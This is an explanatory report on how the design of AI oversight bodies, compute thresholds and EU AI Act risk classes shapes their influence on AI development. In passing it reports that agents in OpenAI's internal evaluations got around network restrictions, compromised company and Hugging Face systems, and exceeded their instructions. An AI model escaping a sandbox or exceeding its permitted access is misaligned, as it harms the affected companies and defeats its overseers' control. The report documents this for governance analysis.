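# How the design of AI oversight bodies shapes their influence on AI development

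## What AI oversight bodies do and how their influence can be measured

An AI oversight body is a standing group, inside or outside a developer, that reviews AI systems or the decisions people make about them. Companies have set up some voluntarily, and legislatures have created others. Many can only give advice, while a few can block the release of a finished model. It is easy to check that such a body exists, but much harder to show that it changed what a developer trained, built or released. When a body does make a difference, its design (its powers, its access to information, who funds it) may explain why, but so may the judgement and courage of its members.

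### The kinds of oversight body

A company ethics board advises management on whether projects fit the company's principles. Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council, for example, recommends whether work on a model should continue and on what conditions. A board safety committee ranks higher because it is made up of directors, who hold legal authority over the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. According to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, a local broadcaster's copy of an official announcement, the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

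Governments run two kinds of oversight body, testing institutes and regulators. A testing institute examines models and reports on them, usually without the power to license them. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites the center's assessments, among other sources, for the estimate that leading Chinese systems trailed the strongest closed American ones by three to eight months in mid-2026. A regulator enforces legal duties, as the European Union's AI Office and national authorities do for the EU's AI Act.

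An outside auditor examines a developer's systems or claims without working inside the company. In May, for example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report on its own models. An embedded evaluator does similar work inside the company, with access close to an employee's. Another METR team began doing this at Anthropic in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

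### The decisions within reach

Developers commit capital before a model exists, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that this pushes them to keep going. It cites an estimate by the technology news site The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. If the argument is right, an oversight body that first reviews a project at release would be objecting to something the developer has already spent years funding.

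*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists the research agenda, training runs and deployment among a developer's high-stakes decisions. These involve many smaller choices. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention which training environments a team filters, which evaluations it runs and which incidents it classes as minor. They write that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that the earlier ones may have made it inevitable.

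Companies usually use a trained model internally before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse once outsiders have access. The stage before release deserves more attention than it usually gets. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened without a product launch, so an oversight body whose remit covered only public releases would have had no decision to make.

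### What counts as influence

An oversight body's influence on AI development is the difference between what a developer trains, builds, delays, redesigns or releases with the body in place and what it would have done without it. Observers see only what the developer does with the body in place, so every claim about influence depends on an estimate of what it would have done otherwise. For example, if a committee approves a release on condition that engineers add a filter they had already planned to add, the minutes will record an intervention that had no influence.

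An oversight body's influence can take four forms: a reversal, a delay, a redesign, or a change the developer makes in advance because it expects a review.

An oversight body's influence is easiest to trace when a developer reverses a plan, because the original plan is usually on record. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before agreeing not to oppose its corporate restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) finds the result a substantial improvement on the company's original proposal, though it still considers the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The attorneys general clearly changed OpenAI's decision, at least in part, but that decision concerned who holds power at the company. The change will influence AI development only if someone later uses that power to alter what OpenAI trains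 or releases.

A delayed model release is easy to observe, but its cause is hard to establish. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) traces the delay to worries among the company's researchers. There were other pressures too. OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions and had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, its chief executive had joined calls for an industry slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet the president the next day. Beaumont does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, which may or may not have played a part. Any one of these factors might have been enough on its own to delay the release.

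In a redesign, the project goes ahead with changes, such as extra safeguards or a narrower group of users. The best evidence is a pair of documents from before and after the review. METR came close to providing such evidence in May, when it published an original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned revisions to the risk report, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. These documents link a change to a review more closely than most public evidence does, but the change was to the report, and improving a report doesn't necessarily change the model.

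An oversight body's influence is hardest to detect when developers change their plans before review. A team that expects a hostile review may drop or reshape a project before submitting anything. Reviewers never see the original plan, so they write no finding about it. Interviews help only somewhat, because engineers may sincerely remember the change as their own judgment, and managers may have reasons to credit or deny the oversight body's influence. Anticipating a review can also undermine its purpose, when a team shapes a project to stay just outside the reviewers' remit.

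### Why counting vetoes misleads

Counting vetoes can understate an oversight body's influence, because teams may drop projects they expect it to reject. Suppose two developers each have ten risky projects under way, all of which would go ahead without oversight. At the first, the safety committee vetoes four. At the second, the teams know the committee's standards well and drop six projects themselves, and the committee approves the other four. The second committee had more influence, since it prevented six projects rather than four, but a count of vetoes would rank it lower. A committee that approved all ten projects would also have no vetoes on record.

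Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem and stop it in time. They warn that "a count of stops is not a score". Frequent stops may reflect vigilant supervision or weak control earlier in the process. They would rather count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop anything. This is a better measure, but it still misses projects that teams altered before submission. A developer could also game it by submitting an inflated plan and then "conceding" the parts it never meant to keep.

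Keeping records earlier would partly address this problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording, before a decision takes effect, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo the decision. The outcome would be added later. If the developer's plan were also recorded before the reviewers saw it, it would provide a rough estimate of *Y*₀.

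*Measuring AI R&D Automation* distinguishes between the capacity for oversight, the oversight people actually achieve, and the demand for oversight. Demand can rise because AI takes part in more of the significant decisions, or because faster progress raises the stakes of each one. A review team could therefore double its output and still fall further behind if demand grows faster.

Outsiders' limited access to evidence is another problem. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, written on joining the Safety and Security Committee, urges the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This standard is sensible but hard to apply at present. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. But outsiders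 cannot fully check the basis for those conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it aimed to protect information that could speed up rival developers.

### Six features in one chain

Several structural features, meaning lasting properties of how people have set oversight up, determine whether a review can reach a decision at all. They work roughly as a chain:

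1. A trigger brings a system, project or company under review.
2. A classification fixes which duties or safeguards apply to it.
3. Someone holds stop authority, the power to prevent or halt training, internal use or release.
4. Reviewers get access to the relevant evidence while there is still time to act on it.
5. Reviewers are independent enough to report what they find.
6. A finding has consequences for the developer.

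If one part of the oversight process fails, the other parts can be of little use. Axon, a maker of police equipment, had an outside ethics board with regular meetings and paid members. In 2022 it announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, so the members' expertise was of little use. Nine of the eleven members resigned. Similarly, if officials mistakenly place a dangerous system in a class with light duties, even a powerful regulator has little to enforce.

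Even insiders who can see the warning signs can be slow to understand them. During the OpenAI incident, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. Staff may also stop reporting problems. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company fired them from its safety staff. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the handling of their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They are parties to a dispute, so their letter is weak evidence about the mood of the whole company. But the mechanism they describe is credible, because a committee that depends on staff to raise problems learns less when they keep quiet.

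An oversight body's independence depends partly on appointments and partly on funding. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that, under the OpenAI settlement, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee will not sit on the commercial company's board. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there is not yet a settled way to fund embedded evaluators.

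Oversight bodies can leave strong powers unused. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers. But according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, FINMA never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

If each of the six steps works in 80% of the cases that matter, and they fail independently, all six work together in only about 26% of cases (0.8⁶). Perfecting one step raises that to about 33%. If one step always fails, the figure is zero however reliable the others are. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps are not independent. A reviewer with stop authority, for example, probably gets better answers to questions. A missing step makes influence less likely but doesn't always rule it out, because the chain covers only the formal route. A body with no power to stop anything can still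 publish its findings, and its members can resign in public.

### Ad hoc and undirected interventions

Some pressure on developers comes from ad hoc interventions rather than standing bodies. An ad hoc intervention is a one-off action, such as a temporary ban, a protest or an emergency pause, that people take without a standing rule calling for it. For example, a halt in stock trading is ad hoc if an official decides to order it that day, but not if the exchange had already set a rule to stop trading when prices fell to a certain level. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. Based on that account, the request appears to be an ad hoc intervention.

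An undirected intervention is pressure or scrutiny that does not aim at a particular risk, developer or decision. Examples are a general call for the industry to be more careful and a permanent duty on every company to publish a statement of AI principles. The GPT-5.6 request was precisely directed but ad hoc, so whether an intervention is directed is separate from whether it is standing. This distinction is relevant to the claim, associated with the systems theorist Donella Meadows and her idea of leverage points, that changing a system's structure has more effect than pushing on it from outside.

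### How good the evidence is

Controlled evidence on AI oversight is scarce. No one has randomly assigned oversight bodies to some leading developers but not others, and there are too few such developers for the experiment to tell us much. Much of the available research describes rules or organisations. Prabhakar and colleagues, for example, compare the AI policies of seven countries and the EU by scoring the provisions in official documents. They state that the scores do not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes.

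Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, looks more closely at practice through case studies of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, based on governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. Frimpong argues that competition can leave oversight formally in place but without practical effect, through ethics teams that can only advise, shorter development cycles that leave less time for review, and responsibility scattered across departments. These explanations are plausible and fit the chain well. But the study is qualitative and covers four companies chosen because they face intense competition, so it cannot show how much of the weakness competition causes, or how often oversight remains effective under the same pressure.

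Supervisors in banking, medicine and pollution control have watched large numbers of banks, trials and factories over decades, often with outcomes they could count, such as losses, deaths or emissions. Advanced AI has a handful of developers, products that change within months, and some feared harms that have not yet happened and so cannot appear in any data. Findings from the older fields about incentives, such as how auditors behave when the audited company pays them, should apply fairly well to AI because the people involved face much the same temptations, but specific numbers should transfer poorly. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on fifty older mechanisms from other fields, say that they borrow principles from banking and market regulation but not the thresholds. They also accept that the theory behind their proposals does not show that the proposals will work.

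## What brings a system under review

Lawmakers and developers have based review on the computing power used in training, the abilities a model shows in tests, the size of the company, the intended use, and the developer's choice to submit a model. Some of these conditions can be checked earlier than others. A developer can estimate the computing power before training starts, but testers can measure abilities only once a model exists, and the use may not be decided until a customer has bought access.

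### Counting training compute

A compute threshold is a trigger set by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For most language models, engineers can estimate that number with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change.

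Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. Reaching the 10²⁶ threshold that California and New York use would take about 167 trillion tokens. Some models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation counts only those, so a model with a trillion parameters can fall below a threshold that a much smaller model exceeds.

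Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they actually achieve). Suppose 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second run for 30 days. The total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵, but 9.8 × 10²⁴ at 38%, which is below it.

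In practice, utilisation varies much more than that. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses the EU's hardware method and puts utilisation at about 85% for continued pretraining but 35% for an early stage of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The developers estimated these figures from smaller training runs. They also counted 32 extra processors that ran another model to grade the answers.

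### The thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) listed this threshold as in force in September 2026, and *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gave the same figure in October. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold or the provider comes to expect that it will, so the duty can arise before training ends. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, track serious incidents and keep it secure.

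*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that the Commission can designate a model by its own decision, even if it falls below the compute threshold, and can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Providers can ask for a reassessment.

A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps identify which models count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model must also be able to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A model can meet both conditions and still not be general-purpose. One example in the Commission's guidelines is a model over 10²³ FLOP that is competent only at transcribing speech. Open-source models can be exempt from some of the ordinary duties, but not from those for systemic risk.

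California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their compute thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. California's definition, reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), both laws distinguish two classes of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Frontier developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are large frontier developers and have additional duties. Because the definitions depend on who trained the model, a company that only builds products on someone else's model falls outside them.

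New York adopted the revenue test this year. The original RAISE Act instead covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Switching the test from spending to revenue changed which companies the law can miss. A start-up that has raised billions, spent $300 million on training and sold almost nothing could have counted as a large developer under the original test, but does not under the new one. Revenue is easier to audit than compute costs, but it is a poor guide to what a company's models can do. The law also counts affiliates' revenue, so a conglomerate cannot avoid it by moving its AI lab into a subsidiary with no sales.

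According to PolicyRisk's summary, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would count a developer as large if it had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million in revenue over the same period. A start-up without sales would therefore avoid the heavier duties on large developers, however much it spent.

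### How capable models stay below the line

Training compute is a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. It becomes less reliable whenever developers find ways to get the same capability from less compute.

Better algorithms let capable models across the industry fall below a fixed compute threshold, even if nobody is trying to avoid a rule. If efficiency doubles every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵ in about three years and four months. The threshold would by then miss models as capable as the ones legislators meant to cover. Cheaper hardware can make the same threshold cover too many models, because it lets more developers train ordinary models above it.

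Other techniques reduce the compute needed for a particular model. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar kinds of reuse can cut compute by up to a factor of ten, so a model that would have needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from scratch might need only 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU's threshold. They estimate that enlarging an already trained model saves 20% to 76%. They caution that these estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings. They also found that fine-tuning raised performance by about 2% once it reached roughly 14% of the original compute, and recommended that the US count fine-tuning compute above 15%. California went further by counting all fine-tuning compute.

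Regulators already count reinforcement learning toward compute thresholds. California's definition mentions it explicitly, and *Thomson* includes it in a calculation under the EU method. But a small amount can change what a model is able to do, a point *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) makes about several kinds of post-training. A developer could take a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, add 5% more compute to teach it a dangerous skill, and still be below the 10²⁵ threshold.

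None of the thresholds Ansari surveyed covers inference compute, which a model uses to answer rather than to train. Yet developers can often substitute it for training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. That extra expense on every answer would make most consumer products unviable, but it would matter less to someone who needs only one successful cyberattack. A customer may also pay for the extra compute instead of the developer, and a count of the developer's operations would then not include it, even if the law covered inference.

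There is much less evidence that developers deliberately stay below a threshold. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argued that the EU threshold gives providers an incentive to optimise their models to fall under it. That is a plausible prediction, but not an observed case. One test would be to look for an unusual number of models just below 10²⁵ FLOP and few just above. At the end of 2024, only around 20 models appeared to be over the threshold, too few to reveal much of a pattern, and the EU's duties did not begin until August 2025. Even a clear pattern would be ambiguous, because smaller models are also cheaper to run. Mid-sized developers may have the most reason to avoid a threshold, since compliance takes a larger share of their budgets.

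### The case for a simple threshold

Despite these problems, compute has practical advantages that no other trigger combines. De Mooy thinks it is inadequate by itself but accepts that it is measurable, knowable before training and tied to expensive hardware. A developer can plan for a review before spending money on training. Officials don't need access to the model to decide whether the rule applies, and they have little room to favour one company over another.

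Critics of compute thresholds would rather judge a model's danger directly. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill with a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, he asked whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks". But evaluators cannot test every model in depth, and compute is an easy way to narrow down which ones to examine. Ansari similarly considers compute thresholds useful for screening but not enough on their own.

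How accurate a threshold needs to be depends on what happens when a model crosses it. If the developer only has to notify a regulator and run some tests, including a harmless model places little burden on it, whereas excluding a dangerous model may mean that nobody examines it. This is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the initial duties light. A threshold that triggered an automatic ban would need to be far more precise than a count of operations can be.

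A compute threshold can also be too high to bring any system under review. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had passed that threshold by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order three weeks later.

### Triggers based on use and capability

A trigger based on intended use works well for a product with a single use. The EU's AI Act, for example, places heavier duties on certain uses of AI. Such a trigger works less well for a general-purpose model, because its provider can describe its purpose broadly and customers may use it for something different. It can also miss risks that arise when systems are combined. De Mooy points out that risk can come from several agents sharing tools and data, while current laws attach duties to the individual model.

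A capability trigger brings a model under review when tests show that it can do something dangerous. Developers use such triggers in the capability tiers of their own safety frameworks. These triggers are closer to what people worry about than a count of operations is, but they rely on somebody running the right test. In an analysis reported by PPC Land (2026), Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations warns that a model may look unremarkable in isolation but become a potent cyber tool inside an automated system with access to real networks. Nguyen also says that too narrow a definition may let developers release dangerous capabilities without evaluation, while too broad a definition will exhaust the small supply of qualified evaluators.

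### Voluntary submission and a secret threshold

The US government has combined a capability trigger with voluntary submission. It already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a more formal process. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes it roughly as follows:

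1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets it.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
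5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, although some news reports said it came before public release. An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days. The final order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

The process has several gaps. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet a threshold based on cyber capabilities. Developers can also decline to take part, and careless ones have the most reason to. Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the resulting framework does not cover open models that have already been released, many of the best of which are Chinese.

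For American companies, participation may be less voluntary than it sounds. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to the government's request for a staggered release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls served as an implicit threat in later negotiations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the company had been planning an open launch, so the case is unusually good evidence that the government changed a release. But officials had not yet finished the framework, so it is evidence of the power of direct pressure rather than of the new trigger.

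The White House's framework for evaluating AI models was ready in early August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but not public. The White House showed a draft to selected companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

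There is a reasonable argument for keeping the test secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass or fail them. Secrecy about the kind and level of capability that leads to review is harder to justify. De Mooy notes that American export controls have long used published thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. The published thresholds let a developer predict whether a rule would apply to its product.

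Another problem, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it, with no outside check on errors. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the Associated Press that this discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with (Newsday, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked the president to publish the framework, arguing that sharing it only with the largest companies disadvantaged smaller and open-source developers.

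Secrecy also makes the trigger's influence almost impossible to assess. If the government reviewed no models for a year, outsiders could not tell whether no model was dangerous, the threshold was too high, or developers had stopped submitting models.

### A narrow definition in pathogen research

A public definition can fail too. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework known as P3CO for reviewing research that might create unusually dangerous pathogens. The funding agency, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), first screened each proposal and referred it to a departmental committee only if the agency could reasonably expect the work to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen".

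To meet that definition, a pathogen had to be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to be highly virulent. It also had to result from work that increased its transmissibility or virulence. The framework excluded some surveillance and vaccine work, and it covered only research that the department was funding.

In about its first five years, the committee reviewed three projects, two of which were influenza projects that had begun before the framework existed. The NIH funded bat coronavirus experiments in Wuhan but did not refer them to the committee, on the grounds that the viruses had not been shown to infect people. So the agency that funded the research also decided whether anyone else would review it.

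The count of three may be low for reasons other than a narrow definition, since few laboratories do such experiments and some scientists may have dropped proposals to avoid a review. But the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, examined the wording in 2023 and concluded that it could miss dangerous work. The board recommended covering pathogens that were likely to be moderately transmissible or virulent, as well as highly so. It also recommended reviewing work that could turn any pathogen into a pandemic threat, even one that originally posed no such threat.

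## Risk classes in law

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that builds an AI system makes the first decision about its risk class, which determines the company's legal duties. The American rules on pathogen research also give the first decision to an interested party.

A risk classification scheme starts with a description of the AI system, usually by its purpose, the product it belongs to or the decisions it affects. A rule assigns that description to a class, and the law attaches duties to the class. Whoever writes the description therefore has some control over the duties, even if the rule is clear and everyone applies it honestly.

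### The EU's four classes

The AI Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. Companies may sell high-risk systems, but only if they meet a long list of requirements. The provider (roughly, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, design the system for human oversight and report serious incidents after sale. Some other systems carry only transparency duties. A chatbot's provider, for example, must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. All other systems are minimal-risk, and the Act sets no duties specific to that class. General-purpose models have separate rules, including the compute threshold for systemic risk.

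*The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, counts 30 articles of the Act on high-risk systems, one on prohibited systems and one on transparency duties. The number of articles is a crude measure of burden, but it suggests how much depends on whether a system is classed as high-risk. A company whose product falls just outside that class avoids most of the requirements it would otherwise face under the Act.

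An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first, based on the Act's Annex I, covers products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A system is high-risk in this way if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body.

The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk by this route only if its purpose matches a listed use, not merely because it works in one of these areas. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission reviews it every year and can add to it.

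### How a provider classifies its own system

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to apply Annex III. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission took comments on the draft until July 23. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The provider states the system's intended purpose in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation.
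2. It checks whether that purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. If not, the system is not high-risk by this route.
3. If it does, the provider checks whether the system profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things like their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.
4. If the system doesn't profile people, the provider can look for an exemption under Article 6(3). The system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a human properly reviews the case, or does preparatory work for an assessment.
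5. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database.

Under Article 6(3), a system may leave the high-risk class if one of the four conditions applies, "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". The article contains no separate test of how dangerous the system is.

The draft closes several loopholes. A provider cannot lower a system's risk class just by requiring a human to approve each output, since that approval might be only symbolic. It also cannot split a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules, because the European Commission would assess modules that jointly influence a decision as one system, including groups of AI agents. If sales materials present a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, the Commission would treat its purpose as including the high-risk uses. Excluding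 those uses in the terms of service would not change this if the marketing promoted them.

The larger weakness is that the provider makes the first judgement and has a financial interest in the result. Suppose meeting the high-risk duties would cost a company €200,000, and the penalty for wrongly claiming an exemption would be €2 million. A company that cared only about money would claim the exemption whenever it thought the chance of being caught was below 10%. Most companies also care about their reputation and their customers. Many wrong classifications will be honest mistakes, but these will probably favour exemption too, since a team has little reason to keep looking for problems once it has found an argument for the cheaper classification.

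Self-classification still has a reasonable defence, since providers know their systems best and national authorities could not examine every product before sale without causing long delays. It then matters how easily authorities can find bad classifications afterwards. An amending law passed in July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the duty to register exempted systems and allows authorities to request the provider's assessment. But the final text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also deletes two items from the registration form, including a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk. Outsiders searching the database will see which condition a company relied on, but not its argument.

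### Two hiring tools

Suppose a software company sells employers two products. One reads applications and ranks the candidates. The other converts CVs into a common format and stores them in a database. Both belong to the employment area of Annex III, which includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people.

The ranking tool is high-risk. It scores individuals on their skills and experience, so it profiles them and does not qualify for the exemption. Even without the rule on profiling, it would meet none of the four conditions, because the ranking shapes who gets an interview. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example and classes the tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override its recommendations.

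The CV tool can claim the exemption because it handles personal data without evaluating anyone, and organising information is a narrow procedural task. The Commission's draft examples include a very similar tool and reach the same result, but they describe its work as a narrow procedural task while citing the paragraph on preparatory tasks. A small company without a lawyer will probably confuse the two conditions as well.

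Small product changes can move the CV tool from exempt to high-risk. If it began labelling some applications as more useful than others, that would be a value judgement, and the exemption for narrow procedural tasks would no longer apply. The boundary is harder to draw for search. The Commission exempts a tool that organises CVs into a database that recruiters can search, but treats as high-risk a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, searches a CV database and produces a shortlist. A recruiter who types "five years' experience, speaks Polish" into the exempt database will also get a list of matching people. The difference may depend on how much the software interprets the query, which the company could change in a routine update.

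The boundary of the high-risk class could influence development even if no official ever looks at the product. To stay out of that class, a company might redesign the product by dropping the ranking feature, or it might keep the feature and only rename it "sorting".

### How often the class is unclear

In *AI Act* (2023), the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business functions under the drafts of the Act then being negotiated. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not determine the class of the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases arose in areas such as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

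Those figures describe an earlier version of the law. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) had grown from the original 106 systems to 641 by September 2024, but the institute cautions that its analysis dates from 2023 and did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption. The systems came mainly from industry and disproportionately from Germany and the EU. Missing information about some systems also contributed to the 40% of unclear results, so vague legal drafting is only part of the explanation. A provider would know more about its own product than these researchers did.

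A later study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, looked at 628 German AI start-ups after the Act had entered into force. The researchers classified each company's highest-risk use of AI using legal expertise, a language model and manual checks. They could not classify 69 of the start-ups, or 11%. Of the other 559, they classified 25.4% as high-risk, 26.3% as subject to transparency duties, 48.3% as low-risk and none as prohibited. The high-risk share of the whole sample would be 34% if all 69 unclear cases were high-risk and 23% if none were, a much narrower range than in the first study.

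The final law may be clearer than the drafts, but the two studies don't establish this. They used different samples and methods, and a procedure that produces more answers doesn't necessarily produce more correct ones. Neither set of answers could be checked against a body of official decisions. In both studies, researchers did the classifying, and they had nothing to gain from a lower class. A better test of self-classification would give the same product descriptions to providers' own lawyers and to regulators, and measure how often the lawyers chose a lower class than the regulators did.

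### The delay of the high-risk duties

Regulators have not yet been able to run such a check because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the duties for Annex III systems moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products (Annex I) moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

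A system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. For example, a ranking tool for private employers first sold in January 2028 must meet every high-risk requirement from the start, while an identical tool first sold in November 2027 need not meet any until its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline. It could also lead them to put off major improvements, such as rebuilding a biased model, to avoid triggering the duties.

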